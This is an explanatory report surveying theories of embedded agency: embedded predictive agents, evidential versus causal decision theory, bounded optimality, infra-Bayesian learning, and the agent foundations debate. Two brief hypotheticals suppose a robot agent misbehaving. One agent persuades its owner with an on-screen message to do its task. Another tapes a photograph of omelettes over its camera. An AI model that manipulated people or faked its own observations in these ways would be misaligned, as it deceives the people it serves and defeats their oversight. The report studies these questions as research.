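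Kenny drops expected free energy and uses one measure for both perception and action, the divergence of the agent's predictions from its model under suitable constraints. The agent treats future states and observations as additional hidden variables to infer, which standard approximation methods can handle. When applied to action, the measure differs only by an entropy term from one version of expected free energy, but others in the field have not used that version. Using one measure is mathematically neater than using two, but Kenny posits it rather than deriving it from anything the agent believes.

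Active inference assumes its decision rule rather than deriving it from Friston's free energy principle. As de Vries states the principle, systems that keep themselves intact can, under suitable assumptions, be described *as if* they minimise variational free energy. That may explain why animals behave as they do, but someone building a robot still has to specify its preferred observations, and a description that fits whatever survives doesn't help her choose them. The assumption is harder to notice because the decision rule is described as inference.

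### Agents that predict themselves

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (November 2025), Alexander Meulemans and colleagues keep rewards separate from beliefs but give the agent beliefs about itself. Each of the agent's hypotheses is a "universe", a rule that assigns probabilities to whole sequences of actions and percepts. A universe includes the agent's own policy, the laws of physics, and the policies of other agents. As in joint AIXI, the agent treats its own actions as evidence about its universe.

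Suppose a robot in the Prisoner's Dilemma thinks the robot in the other room may have the same program. If it presses C, it gives more credence to universes in which both robots press C, and it considers the other robot more likely to press C. The robot compares its options using these conditional forecasts, as evidential decision theory does.

How similar do the robots need to be? In another common version of the dilemma, each robot gets 3 if both press C and 1 if both press D. If only one presses D, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Let p be the probability that the twin makes the same choice as the robot, whether that is C or D.

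EU(C) = 3p + 0 × (1 − p) = 3p

EU(D) = 1 × p + 5 × (1 − p) = 5 − 4p

C is better when 3p > 5 − 4p, which means p is above 5/7, or about 0.71. With the payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 from earlier in the report, the threshold is 3/4. A causal decision theorist would press D even at p = 1.

Meulemans and colleagues also show how robots could come to recognise each other as twins. Two robots play the dilemma repeatedly, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and each tries to maximise only its payoff in the current round. Each begins with a credence α that the other has the same policy, and a credence 1 − α that the other's policy is an independent draw from the same range. Pressing C raises a robot's payoff from 1 to 2 if the other is a copy, but lowers it by 1 if the other is unrelated, whatever that other robot does. So a robot should press C when its credence that the other is a copy is above 0.5.

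Suppose α is 0.1 and both robots start by pressing D. Their moves match every time, as copies' moves would, whereas two unrelated robots would probably differ eventually. Let m be the prior probability that a randomly drawn policy would have pressed D in every round so far. The credence in the copy hypothesis is then α / (α + (1 − α)m). For illustration, let m be 0.05 + 0.95/2ᵏ after k rounds, so that one policy in twenty always presses D.

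| Rounds of both pressing D | m | Credence that the other is a copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.50 (just above) |

From the fifth round on, both robots press C. If α had been 0.04, they would have pressed D for ever, because m never falls below 0.05 and the credence could never reach 0.5. The prior determines whether two identical agents ever cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues argue that α should be large, since the description of a universe with two copies of one agent is roughly half as long as that of a universe with two different agents of similar complexity. They also prove that a prior favouring simple universes always makes the agent's policy informative about its environment.

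### When the truth depends on the prior

To learn in this way, the agent needs a grain of truth, meaning that its prior must include the true universe. This is harder to ensure when the agent is part of that universe. The agent's policy depends on its prior, so changing the prior changes the universe that the prior has to include. Suppose a designer finds that a robot's policy is missing from its twin's hypotheses and adds it. The twin now has different beliefs, so it may adopt a new policy, which may be missing from the first robot's hypotheses. Adding that policy could change the first robot's policy, and so on. The designer therefore needs a class of universes that already contains the agents who reason about it.

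Reflective oracles provide one such class. Meulemans and colleagues also construct an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, and prove that one exists. It is a predictor that programs inside its own hypotheses can consult. If the agent has a grain of truth, its forecasts of its percepts and its own actions converge on the true probabilities.

They describe where such agents end up as a *subjective embedded equilibrium*. It has two conditions:

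1. Each agent's policy is the best one by its own conditional forecasts.
2. Each agent's forecasts of what will happen match the true probabilities.

In the approximate version, the forecast probability of any event may differ from its true probability by up to a small amount ε. Their theorem covers games that repeat forever and in which every agent sees all the moves. If the agents have a grain of truth and give every possible history some probability, then for any ε above zero, there is a time after which, with probability above 1 − ε, they are playing an approximate equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, unlike in a Nash equilibrium, both robots can press C in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

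The second condition covers only what actually happens. Once both robots always press C, nothing they see can correct their beliefs about pressing D. A robot might be almost certain that both will press C. If it gives its remaining credence to both pressing D, pressing D looks bad. If it gives that credence to pressing D while its twin presses C, pressing D looks better than pressing C. As the remaining credence shrinks to zero, both sets of beliefs match everything the robot observes, but they make different buttons look better.

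This becomes a serious weakness in more general environments, where agents must also learn what rewards they will get. Meulemans and colleagues prove that *any* combination of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some beliefs. A robot cook that believes cracking an egg would destroy the kitchen could throw away every egg and never discover its mistake, because its predictions about the discarded eggs would be perfectly accurate. They conclude that rational learning isn't enough and that agents need to explore.

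They also define a stricter equilibrium in which everyone agrees how to judge acts that nobody takes. It requires someone outside the game to specify which universes are possible and how likely each is. If the designer says that both robots always run the same program, a robot that pressed D would be in a universe where both pressed D. This is a clear way to state what "would" means for such agents, but the answer comes from whoever specifies the universes.

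A dualistic agent can also learn to cooperate here, but for a different reason. In one of the paper's examples, each agent thinks its environment may copy its move, so it presses C to *cause* the other to press C. This belief is false, since the other agent chooses independently at the same moment, but every round confirms it.

### Choosing how to use the predictions

The embedded agent's predictions don't force it to follow EDT. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, show why with a simple model. A hidden state s, such as the twin's program, influences both the agent's action a and its percept e. The agent can forecast e in two ways:

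EDT: P(e | a) = Σ P(e | s, a) · P(s | a)

CDT: P(e | do(a)) = Σ P(e | s, a) · P(s)

The only difference is whether the action changes the agent's credence in the hidden state. The same model supplies both P(s | a) and P(s), so even an agent that predicts perfectly could use either. If the agent's policy is unrelated to the environment under its prior, the difference disappears.

Everitt and his coauthors give an example in which EDT looks worse than CDT. A parasite makes people fond of cats, and someone hands you a kitten. Suppose half of all people have the parasite, and 80 per cent of them would stroke the kitten, compared with 40 per cent of people without it. Stroking the kitten is worth 1 and having the parasite is worth −10. Your credence that you have the parasite is 2/3 if you stroke the kitten and 1/4 if you don't, so under EDT the expected value is −5.67 for stroking it and −2.5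 for leaving it alone, and EDT recommends leaving it alone. CDT uses a credence of 1/2 either way, which gives −4 for stroking it and −5 for leaving it alone, so CDT recommends stroking it. CDT's advice seems better, because stroking the kitten can't infect you. A defender of EDT could reply that you already know how much you like the kitten, and that you learn nothing more by stroking it.

Both formulas are for a single choice. When an agent acts repeatedly, Everitt and colleagues find one natural way to extend CDT but two ways to extend EDT, depending on whether the agent updates on its next action alone or on its whole policy. Suppose a predictor has already filled a glass box or left it empty. Tomorrow a robot will look into the box and then take either that box alone or the box and $1,000. The robot's next action is to switch itself off for the night. Updating on that action gives it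 no evidence about whether the box is full, but updating on a policy of taking the glass box alone gives it evidence tonight that it is. A designer who has settled on EDT therefore still has to choose which kind of updating the agent should use.

They also require the agent's model to give every action some probability, so that EDT can evaluate them all. But the agent's policy is deterministic, so its model has to be slightly wrong about the agent. Meulemans and colleagues need a similar condition, which they call a grain of uncertainty. The condition is easy to meet, for example by including in the model a universe where everything is random. But if the robot uses the bin only in that universe, it will evaluate that action by what happens there.

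Meulemans and colleagues explicitly chose EDT, in the version that updates on the next action. One reason is practical, since current AI models estimate conditional probabilities and can't easily be used to calculate the effects of an intervention. The other is that EDT gives agents ways to cooperate that CDT doesn't. This second reason is a judgement about how a good agent should turn out, made before they settled the design, and it is very close to what the LessWrong commenter meant by decision theory.

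## Judging whole programs by their results

Meulemans and colleagues chose EDT partly because of how they expected the resulting agents to behave. A designer could also judge an entire program by its behavior. She would run each candidate in the situations it is likely to meet, measure how well it does and keep the best one, without having to say what the program believes.

### The best program for a given machine

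Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian made this standard exact in 1995, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. Take a machine M, a class E of environments with a probability for each, and a function U that scores the whole history of what happens. A program is *bounded optimal* if no other program that M can run has a higher expected score:

l* = argmax E[U(history when M runs l in an environment drawn from E)], over all programs l that M can run

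If a program takes too long to calculate, the world changes in the meantime and the resulting history gets a lower score, so the scoring needs no separate penalty for thinking.

Suppose the robot cook sorts eggs on a conveyor belt. It scores 1 for each egg it sorts correctly, −2 for each one it gets wrong, and 0 for each egg that passes unsorted. A program called Careful takes four seconds per egg and is right 99 per cent of the time. Another, called Quick, takes one second and is right 90 per cent of the time.

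| Score per minute | Slow computer, 60 eggs a minute | Slow computer, 10 eggs a minute | Computer four times as fast, 60 eggs a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 14.55 | 9.7 | 58.2 |
| Quick | 42 | 7 | 42 |

Quick is the better program when the computer is slow and the belt is busy, even though it is ten times as likely to misjudge an egg. Neither program has to contain a credence. Quick, for example, could be a list of egg weights with "keep" or "discard" next to each.

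Russell and Subramanian claim that bounded optimality is desirable, that people can construct programs that provably have it, and that AI could usefully be defined as the study of it, though they were less sure that this definition would last. For one class of designs, they show how to find the best configuration efficiently. They also define a weaker property, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program has this property if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it does at least as well as any program on the original machine once the environments are complex enough. This kind of allowance would let Careful qualify on the busy belt, since Careful on the faster computer does better than Quick on the slow one.

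### An agent that is only bits

Bounded optimality protects the program from the world in one respect, because M keeps running the same program whatever happens. In a real kitchen, steam could damage the processor or the owner could edit the code. In 2012 Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed a theory without this protection, space-time embedded intelligence. As Wyeth and Hutter describe it, the theory allows several degrees of embeddedness. In the most extreme version, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes its environment.

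The designer's problem is then which bits to write. After that, the laws of the universe determine whether anything reads, copies or erases them. The best agent of a given size is the string of bits that leads to the best expected future, judged by the designer's own credences and utilities.

Wyeth and Hutter think this definition captures all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. In the kitchen, for example, the best string might be a sorting program or a message on the robot's screen that persuades the owner to sort the eggs herself. Both count as agents, and the definition doesn't help the designer find either.

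### The designer's beliefs

These standards still need credences and utilities, but those belong to the designer. Suppose she is choosing between Careful and Quick for the slow computer, and has credence q that the belt will carry 60 eggs a minute and 1 − q that it will carry 10. Careful has an expected score of 9.7 + 4.85q and Quick has 7 + 35q, so Careful is better only if q is below about 0.09. The choice also depends on her utilities. If a misjudged egg lost 20 points instead of 2, Quick would lose points on average and Careful would score higher in every column.

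This doesn't stop someone from building an egg sorter, because she has beliefs about conveyor belts and can use those beliefs without a theory of what beliefs are. But the approach is a weaker answer to the LessWrong author's complaint, because it leaves the designer's credences unexplained, just as interpretation maps left the observer's unexplained.

The formula for bounded optimality is the expected-utility formula with programs in place of acts. A designer who adopts it takes decision theory out of the robot, where it might have wasted time, but still uses it to judge the robot. She also can't compare every program one by one, since there are more than 10³⁰⁰ possible 1,000-bit programs. She needs some idea of how a good program works before she starts searching, and an obvious candidate is that it weighs probabilities and utilities.

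### Single decisions and improvement over time

A designer who doesn't trust her credences could ask for a program that learns. She would then judge it by how much it improves, without needing to know in advance what it will find.

Demski and John Wentworth, another agent theorist, argued on LessWrong about whether this is the right standard. Wentworth pictured an embedded agent as a piece of circuitry somewhere in the universe that takes in information, calculates for a while and outputs one decision aimed at a goal. Demski pictured something more like a flow through a fluid. He argued that we can't expect an agent with limited time to think to get any particular decision right. Even if it understands its situation, it may not yet have learned how to act in it. But we can expect it to improve over time, if nothing kills it first. He also objected that decision theory usually starts from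 a given problem without explaining how the agent got into it, and leaves how the agent forms beliefs to some other theory.

Wentworth offered cats as a counterexample, since people could see that cats pursue goals long before anyone knew about evolution, and cats neither live forever nor converge on perfect behaviour. He thought researchers should first work out what it means to make a single decision well, then ask which processes produce things that can do it. Demski replied that cats don't get everything right the first time either. He suspected that discoveries about learning would be easier to make, because researchers had neglected it. But he conceded that theories of long-run learning tend to avoid finite problems, and said he had sometimes thought the single decision was the harder case.

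Each of them has a point. A robot that ruins every omelette for a year and then never makes another mistake meets a long-run standard, but its owner would have thrown it out. On the other hand, Quick will sometimes put a bad egg in with the good ones, and we can tell whether that was a fault in the program only by seeing how the program does over many eggs.

### Hypotheses that make promises

In 2023 Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer published a theory of *bounded inductive rationality*, which applies the long-run standard to choices. An agent faces one decision problem after another. It has a stock of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward for taking it. The agent picks an option and states how much reward it expects. Roughly, it is rational if it meets two conditions:

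1. In the long run, it doesn't overestimate its rewards on average.
2. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects, the agent keeps testing it by doing what it recommends. The agent may go on rejecting it only if its rewards in those tests fall further and further short of its promises.

The hypotheses have to be quick to compute, but they don't have to describe the world. One way to build such an agent is to give each hypothesis some money and hold an auction for every decision. The hypothesis that predicts the highest reward determines the decision, pays the amount it predicted and receives the actual reward, so hypotheses that keep overestimating run out of money.

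This deals with a repeated version of the five-and-ten problem. Suppose the agent keeps taking the $5 note and correctly expects a reward of 5. A hypothesis that recommends the $10 note predicts a reward of 10, which is always more than the agent expects, and the prediction is correct in every test. The agent therefore can't keep rejecting the hypothesis. The agent that used logical induction had no such guarantee.

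The agent also takes only the opaque box in a repeated Newcomb's problem, provided that the predictor foresees the tests too. A hypothesis that recommends taking both boxes and promises more than $1 million receives only $1,000 when tested and loses its money. A hypothesis that recommends the opaque box and promises a little less than $1 million can deliver that amount. This result doesn't require building CDT or EDT into the agent. The theory is less decisive when such agents play each other. Oesterheld and his coauthors proved that the agents may settle on many different outcomes, roughly any that gives each player more than it could guarantee for itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that includes both robots pressing C.

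However, some of the tests may be dangerous. If a hypothesis predicts that microwaving unbroken eggs will make a good omelette, the agent may have to try it, even though the eggs could explode. The conditions also apply only in the long run, so they don't limit how badly the agent does in the short run.

### Learners that face a predictor

More conventional learners behave differently in Newcomb's problem. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), by James Bell, Linda Linsefors, Oesterheld and Joar Skalse, studies such learners, which estimate the value of each action from past rewards and come to prefer the actions with the highest estimates.

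*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a small version of the problem. The clear box contains $1, and the opaque box contains $10 or nothing. Suppose a learner takes the opaque box alone with probability p. A perfect predictor knows p but can't foresee the learner's random choice, so she puts the $10 in the opaque box with probability p.

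| | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Take the opaque box alone | 10p |
| Take both boxes | 10p + 1 |

Whatever p is, the learner finds that taking both boxes pays $1 more, so it takes both more often. As p falls, the opaque box is empty more often. If the learner's behavior settles, it always takes both boxes and gets $1 a round, when it could have had $10 a round by always taking only the opaque box.

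A policy is *ratifiable* if every action it uses is best, given that the agent follows that policy. In this example, always taking both boxes is the only ratifiable policy. As Aryal and colleagues report, Bell and his coauthors proved that learners of this kind can converge only to ratifiable policies, so they may never reach the best policy.

Reinforcement learners don't necessarily follow CDT. The designer hasn't chosen a decision theory, and which one the learner appears to follow depends on how the predictor works. If the predictor could foresee each random choice, taking the opaque box alone would pay $10 and taking both would pay $1, so the same learner would end up taking only the opaque box, as EDT recommends.

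Aryal and colleagues avoid this problem by having their agent compare policies directly. If the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, always taking only the opaque box earns $9 on average, and always taking both earns $2. The agent finds the best policy at every accuracy, switching from both boxes to one when the accuracy rises above 55 per cent. But they gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it didn't have to learn anything.

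### Beliefs as sets of probabilities

Aryal and colleagues built their agent on infra-Bayesianism, a theory by the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel. The theory is part of Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, in which she studies what a learner can guarantee, in what kinds of world, and with how much data and computing time. She hopes the answers will help people build AI systems that share human goals.

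An infra-Bayesian belief is a convex set of probability distributions, meaning that every mixture of two distributions in the set is also in the set. The agent has no credences about which distribution in the set is right, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. It judges each act by its lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set, and chooses the act whose lowest expected utility is highest.

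Suppose the robot cook knows only that the probability of a good egg is between 0.4 and 0.9. The utilities are the ones in the omelette table.

| | Probability 0.4 | Probability 0.9 | Worst case | At the midpoint, 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | 3 | 5.5 | 3 | 4.25 |
| Break into saucer | 3.4 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 3.65 |
| Throw away | 3.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.05 |

A Bayesian who averaged over the range would use the bowl. The infra-Bayesian robot uses the saucer, which is worth at least 3.4 whatever the probability is. (If it may choose at random, it can do slightly better. Using the saucer three times in four and throwing the egg away otherwise is worth exactly 3.5 at every probability.)

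Kosoy defends this caution in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, an interview with Filan. She says that when nothing in a Bayesian agent's prior matches the true world, the agent may fail to learn even the parts of the world it could have understood.

For example, suppose a robot watches a string of bits in which every even bit is 1. The odd bits follow no rule that the robot has considered, but so far they have all been 1 too. Under hypothesis A, each even bit is certain to be 1 and each odd bit has a 0.1 chance of being 1. Under hypothesis B, those chances are 0.6 for even bits and 0.5 for odd bits. Each observed pair of bits therefore has probability 0.1 under A and 0.3 under B, so every pair triples the odds of B against A. The robot's credence that the next even bit will be 1 approaches 0.6, even though A was exactly right about the even bits.

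An infra-Bayesian robot can include the hypothesis that the even bits are all 1 and the odd bits can be anything. The odd bits can't count against this hypothesis, because it allows any values for them.

### What the sets guarantee

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, give the example of a robot that learns to clean and cook in a house with people in it. Fixed probabilities describe the pans fairly well. The people are harder to predict, and may react to what the robot did yesterday, so the robot's hypotheses give only a set of probabilities for what they will do. The agent's regret over T rounds is

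R = T · V − E[total reward]

where V is the most that someone could guarantee per round if she knew the true hypothesis but not what would happen within the limits it sets. If regret grows more slowly than T, the agent's average reward eventually reaches V or comes arbitrarily close to it.

In the omelette example, with one pure act per egg, V is 3.4. If every egg turns out to be good, a robot that always uses the saucer gets 4 per egg and has no regret by this measure, although the bowl would have given it 6. But several hypotheses can be true at once, and the agent has to do well by every one that is true. If the robot also considers the hypothesis that at least nine eggs in ten are good, which is true in this case, it has to learn to average about 5.5 per egg, which means using the bowl.

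At least one of the agent's partial descriptions must therefore be true, but the agent doesn't need to have considered a complete description that matches the true world. This is a much weaker form of the grain-of-truth condition.

Appel and Kosoy also work out when low regret is possible. Earlier researchers had defined a *decision-estimation coefficient* for hypotheses that give single probabilities. It measures how much reward an agent may have to give up when it can't tell the true hypothesis from what it currently believes. The agent keeps this loss small by choosing actions that either do well under all the hypotheses it can't rule out or help tell them apart. For hypotheses that give sets of probabilities, the comparison is no longer symmetric, because a vague hypothesis can allow everything a precise one predicts and more. Appel and Kosoy adjust the coefficient for this and show that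 it determines which classes of hypotheses are learnable, meaning that regret grows no faster than T raised to some power below 1. Their agent's estimates come from a procedure modelled on a prediction market, much like the one in logical induction.

They don't say how to run it in a reasonable time. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, October 2026) does so for a special case. Actions and outcomes are points inside balls, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that limits the average outcome of each action. The basic algorithm keeps a region of plausible outcomes and repeats the action with the best worst case inside that region. If the average outcome falls outside, the algorithm enlarges the region to include it. This can happen only a small number of times, so most rounds go well. A refined version has regret of order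 √T over T rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. Over a million rounds, that is about a thousand units of reward, times a factor that depends on the problem.

Small changes make the problem intractable. If the outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball, which is the natural shape for probabilities over a finite list, finding the best action is NP-hard even for an agent that already knows the true hypothesis, so no known method keeps computing time manageable in the worst cases. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example where finding the best action is easy but learning is still hard. Infra-Bayesian agents can do without a complete model of the world, but nobody has yet shown that one of realistic size could run in an environment like a kitchen.

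### The price of caution

Aryal and colleagues tested their infra-Bayesian agent, which they call the first working implementation of its kind, on a two-armed slot machine. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In risky worlds, the better-paying arm also occasionally loses the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has no credence about whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents in the table pick whichever arm has the higher expected reward.

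| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 0.99 | Bayesian, credence 0.99 in a risky world | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 0.99 | Bayesian, credence 0.01 in a risky world | 0.650 | 609.6 |
| 0.01 | Infra-Bayesian | 0 | 39.6 |
| 0.01 | Bayesian, credence 0.01 in a risky world | 0.015 | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with a good prior. In the mostly safe worlds, its median regret is 39.6, which is 99 times that of the Bayesian with a good prior. Each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to the regret there, so 39.6 corresponds to 99 such pulls.

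The wrong prior also had to be quite extreme. The figures imply that a pull of the trapped arm loses 9.6 on average in a risky world. A Bayesian who knew which arm was which would avoid the trapped one if her credence in a risky world were above 0.04. So the experiment supports caution when a designer has no idea how dangerous the world is, but gives little reason for it if she has even a rough idea.

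In another test, one arm pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown process may change both probabilities every round. The agent always pulls the second arm because its worst-case probability is higher. It wouldn't switch even if the first arm kept paying more, since an adversary might be luring it. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would choose the same arm.

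### Finding oneself in the world

All these agents still receive observations through a fixed channel. Kosoy and Appel's *infra-Bayesian physicalism* removes the channel. Kosoy told Filan that Orseau and Ring had tried to solve the same problem but that their approach had not caught on.

She illustrates the problem with a towel over an AI's camera. A dualistic agent describes the world by what it sees, so it can easily describe the moment when every pixel goes black, and it may take seriously the hypothesis that the laws of physics change at that moment. From the outside, covering a camera is an ordinary event, and a law of physics that mentioned it would be very contrived.

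A physicalist agent's hypotheses describe the universe from outside. Each is a joint belief about the state of the physical world and the outputs of all possible programs. To find out which programs the world is running, the agent uses what Kosoy and Appel call the bridge transform. The agent supposes that a program outputs 0, then that it outputs 1, and compares the physical worlds that would result. If they would look the same, the agent has no reason to think that the world is running the program. If they would be completely different, it can be sure that the world is. If they would partly overlap, it assigns a probability in between.

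The agent then applies this test to its own source code, which it is assumed to know. To check whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, it asks whether the world the hypothesis describes would be different if its program, given a red room as input, raised its left hand instead of its right. If so, that world contains the agent looking at a red room. This is an answer to a question that reflective oracles left open, which is how a robot that can reason about programs could locate itself among physical events.

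In the original version of the theory, an agent's preferences can only favour more programs running. The agent can never be certain that a program is *not* running, because a finer description of the universe might reveal it somewhere, and it plans for the worst case. If it wanted some program not to run, the worst case would always be that the program was running anyway, whatever the agent did. An agent could therefore want there to be happy people but couldn't want there to be fewer suffering ones. Kosoy called this the weirdest and most controversial part of the theory. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) offers new definitions that remove the restriction.

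She also told Filan that the original article had not proved any limits on the agent's losses. She thought simple limits could be proved, for example when the agent can do a harmless experiment to find out which universe it is in.

### Rebuilding belief and choice together

Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, call their theory "a new formal decision theory". The description fits, because their agents have utilities or losses, compare policies and choose the best by a stated rule. But the theory includes its own account of belief, rather than adding a rule for acting to an existing one. The way the agents update shows how closely belief and the rule for acting are connected.

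Suppose the robot cook doesn't know which of two suppliers sent its eggs, and has no credences about it. Half of each supplier's eggs are brown and half are white. Brown eggs are good with probability 0.9 if they're from supplier A and 0.4 if they're from supplier B. White eggs need no decision, and are worth 0 to the robot if they're from A and 10 if they're from B. For brown eggs, the robot has to choose between the bowl and the saucer.

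| | Supplier A | Supplier B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the colour: bowl | 2.75 | 6.5 | 2.75 |
| Before seeing the colour: saucer | 1.95 | 6.7 | 1.95 |
| After seeing brown, ignoring white: bowl | 5.5 | 3 | 3 |
| After seeing brown, ignoring white: saucer | 3.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

Before it sees the egg, the robot plans to use the bowl if the egg is brown. If it then sees a brown egg and stops considering the possibility of a white one, as a Bayesian would, it uses the saucer instead, even though its plan already allowed for everything it has learned.

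Infra-Bayesian updating prevents this. Each element of the agent's belief is a pair, made up of a measure μ (probabilities that may add up to less than 1) and a number b. When the agent observes an event L, it replaces the pair with

(μ restricted to L, b + the expected utility that μ gives to everything outside L)

For the robot, the number is 0.5 × 0 = 0 for supplier A and 0.5 × 10 = 5 for supplier B. Adding these back makes A the worst case again, so the robot sticks with the bowl. The full rule also rescales the result, but this doesn't affect the choice. Kosoy acknowledges that the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had already found an equivalent rule in a different mathematical form.

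The robot's state of belief after seeing a brown egg now includes how much it would have valued a white one, so with different utilities it would have reached a different updated belief from the same evidence. With the expected-utility formula, somebody could work out the credences first and pass them to a separate theory of choice. The two steps can't be separated here, so this decision theory doesn't take belief as given and leave it unexplained. It does leave open which of the robot's circuits hold the pairs.

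## Whether decision theory has to come before design

Someone who wants to build an embedded agent could first work out what a good one would do, as the LessWrong commenter proposed, or could build something, see how it fails and improve it. Nobody yet knows how to run an infra-Bayesian agent in a kitchen, but companies have built AI agents that write software and browse the web, and they did it without a theory of embedded agency.

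Researchers who take the first approach call their subject agent foundations. According to LessWrong's *Agent Foundations*, an index of posts on the subject, some people think AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people want them to) depends on resolving basic confusions about agents. Others prefer more practical methods.

### MIRI's reasons

MIRI's original agenda covered decision theory, reasoning about logic, reasoning about a world that contains the reasoner, and trusting a successor whose thoughts one can't predict. MIRI wanted to remove confusion about what good reasoning is, not to produce a decision theory for programmers to install. It argued that, with enough trial and error, someone who knew no probability theory could build a machine that reasons with probabilities, much as evolution produced people. But that person would struggle to judge which designs were promising,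 predict how a design would behave, or find the cause when it went wrong. MIRI thought AI designers were in this position with counterfactuals, the "what would happen if" questions behind the five-and-ten problem.

MIRI also compared decision theory to the law of gravity. Designing a rocket is very different from discovering the inverse-square law of gravity, but an engineer who knows the law has a much easier job. This supports a weaker claim than the commenter's. MIRI's own example of evolution shows that a builder can succeed without the theory if she can recover from enough failures. MIRI worried that AI developers can't, because they may make irreversible design decisions before they understand what they are building.

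Coordination was another source of confusion. Suppose the two robots in the Prisoner's Dilemma can each think for a minute. Each can work out what both would do with one second to think, then with two, and so on, which makes a single game something like a repeated one. This can help, because players in repeated games can reward each other for pressing C. But each robot might suspect that the other will press C only one time in a hundred, and only if its partner does the same. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, going along with this earns an average of 1.01, while a robot facing constant defection gets at most 1. Both may therefore go along with it, although they could get 2 each by always pressing C. MIRI knew of mathematical devices that would help, but one works only if every player has access to it, and another leaves players open to exploitation.

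The commenter called agent design ill-posed without desiderata, and these robots illustrate the point. An engineer who saw them press D almost every time might call it a failure, or she might agree with the many decision theorists who think D is the rational choice. Running the robots again wouldn't tell her which view was right. The argument is weaker for the robot cook that tapes a photograph of omelettes over its camera. Its owner can see that there is no breakfast, and a builder can learn a lot from failures she can recognise without a theory.

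### Whether there is a theory to find

MIRI's comparison with gravity assumes that good reasoning has laws simple enough to discover. The AI researcher Richard Ngo used to doubt this. He used the phrase "realism about rationality" for thinking of intelligence as if it were a subject like physics.

A reader of *Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025), an essay about research methods, quotes an old exchange in which someone defended this way of thinking to Ngo by describing two groups of early astronomers. One group insists that planets follow a simple rule and must therefore move in circles, while the other thinks nature is too messy for any such rule. The defender argued that the first group is wrong about circles, but its successors will be the ones who find the answer. Ngo replied that planetary motion is unusually easy to describe mathematically, and that someone who wants to know what makes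 people happy, or which start-ups will succeed, may learn more from experiments than from elegant equations that rest on unjustified simplifications.

Ngo also pointed out that many ways of thinking obviously work even though they conflict with the Bayesian ideal. The usual defence is that the ideal still sets limits on what any reasoner can do, and that people can apply it to small problems. For example, someone who wants to know which readers voted on a forum post can list the combinations that would produce the final score and weigh them by each reader's voting habits. This is one of Savage's small worlds, and somebody again has to judge that it leaves out nothing important.

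By autumn 2025 Ngo had changed his mind. He wrote in a comment on Altair's essay that he now accepted something very close to realism about rationality, and that researchers should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics.

In February 2026 Wyeth, a former co-author of Hutter's on AIXI, argued for something closer to Ngo's old view. *We are confused about agency* (Wyeth, 2026) discusses a slogan that people often use to argue for delaying AI until mathematicians know more. Wyeth is about 65 per cent confident that the slogan is wrong. He says that economists, statisticians and computer scientists have already developed powerful concepts for describing agents, and that agency may be complicated in the way that life is. Living things share principles such as evolution and limits such as those of thermodynamics, but work by many different mechanisms. Wyeth thinks expected utility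 theory works well for ideal agents, but he sees no reason to expect an equally elegant theory for agents with limited computing power.

A reader called Richard, apparently Richard Ngo, replied that the flaws in expected utility theory suggest that a better theory can be found, just as problems with older ideas of space and time did before Einstein. In a separate reply, a reader argued that a theory of limited agents should become a theory of unlimited agents as the limits are removed. Wyeth answered that this describes what a clean theory would be like but doesn't prove that one exists.

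Wyeth is right about the logic, but the disagreement also depends on what a theory has to do. Russell and Subramanian's definition of bounded optimality fits on one line and covers limited agents of every kind. But it doesn't help anyone find the best program, which for the egg sorter changed with the speed of the belt. We may already have a clean theory if it only has to define success, but Wyeth's doubts seem reasonable if it has to guide a designer to a good program. Kosoy and Pathak's results also support these doubts, since a small change in the shape of the possible outcomes made an easy problem intractable.

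Tsvi Benson-Tilsen accepted the comparison between agency and life but thought it counted against Wyeth. A biologist who had just learned Linnaeus's system could classify species and think the subject was in good order, without suspecting how much she would later learn from Darwin. Wyeth suspected that our understanding of agency is more formal and unified than biology was in 1800, though he admitted that he didn't know the history well enough to be sure. Neither can easily settle this, because people who lack an important concept usually don't know it.

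They also disagree about what to study first. Wyeth would concentrate on particular problems, such as how people could read what a system has learned, or what it means for a system to reliably let people correct it (corrigibility). He notes that a designer has to understand only the agent she is building, just as programmers can write programs they can verify, although they can't verify every program somebody else might write. Benson-Tilsen replied that an agent may change itself, so a designer has to know which of its features will last, and he thinks this requires a much better understanding of minds in general.

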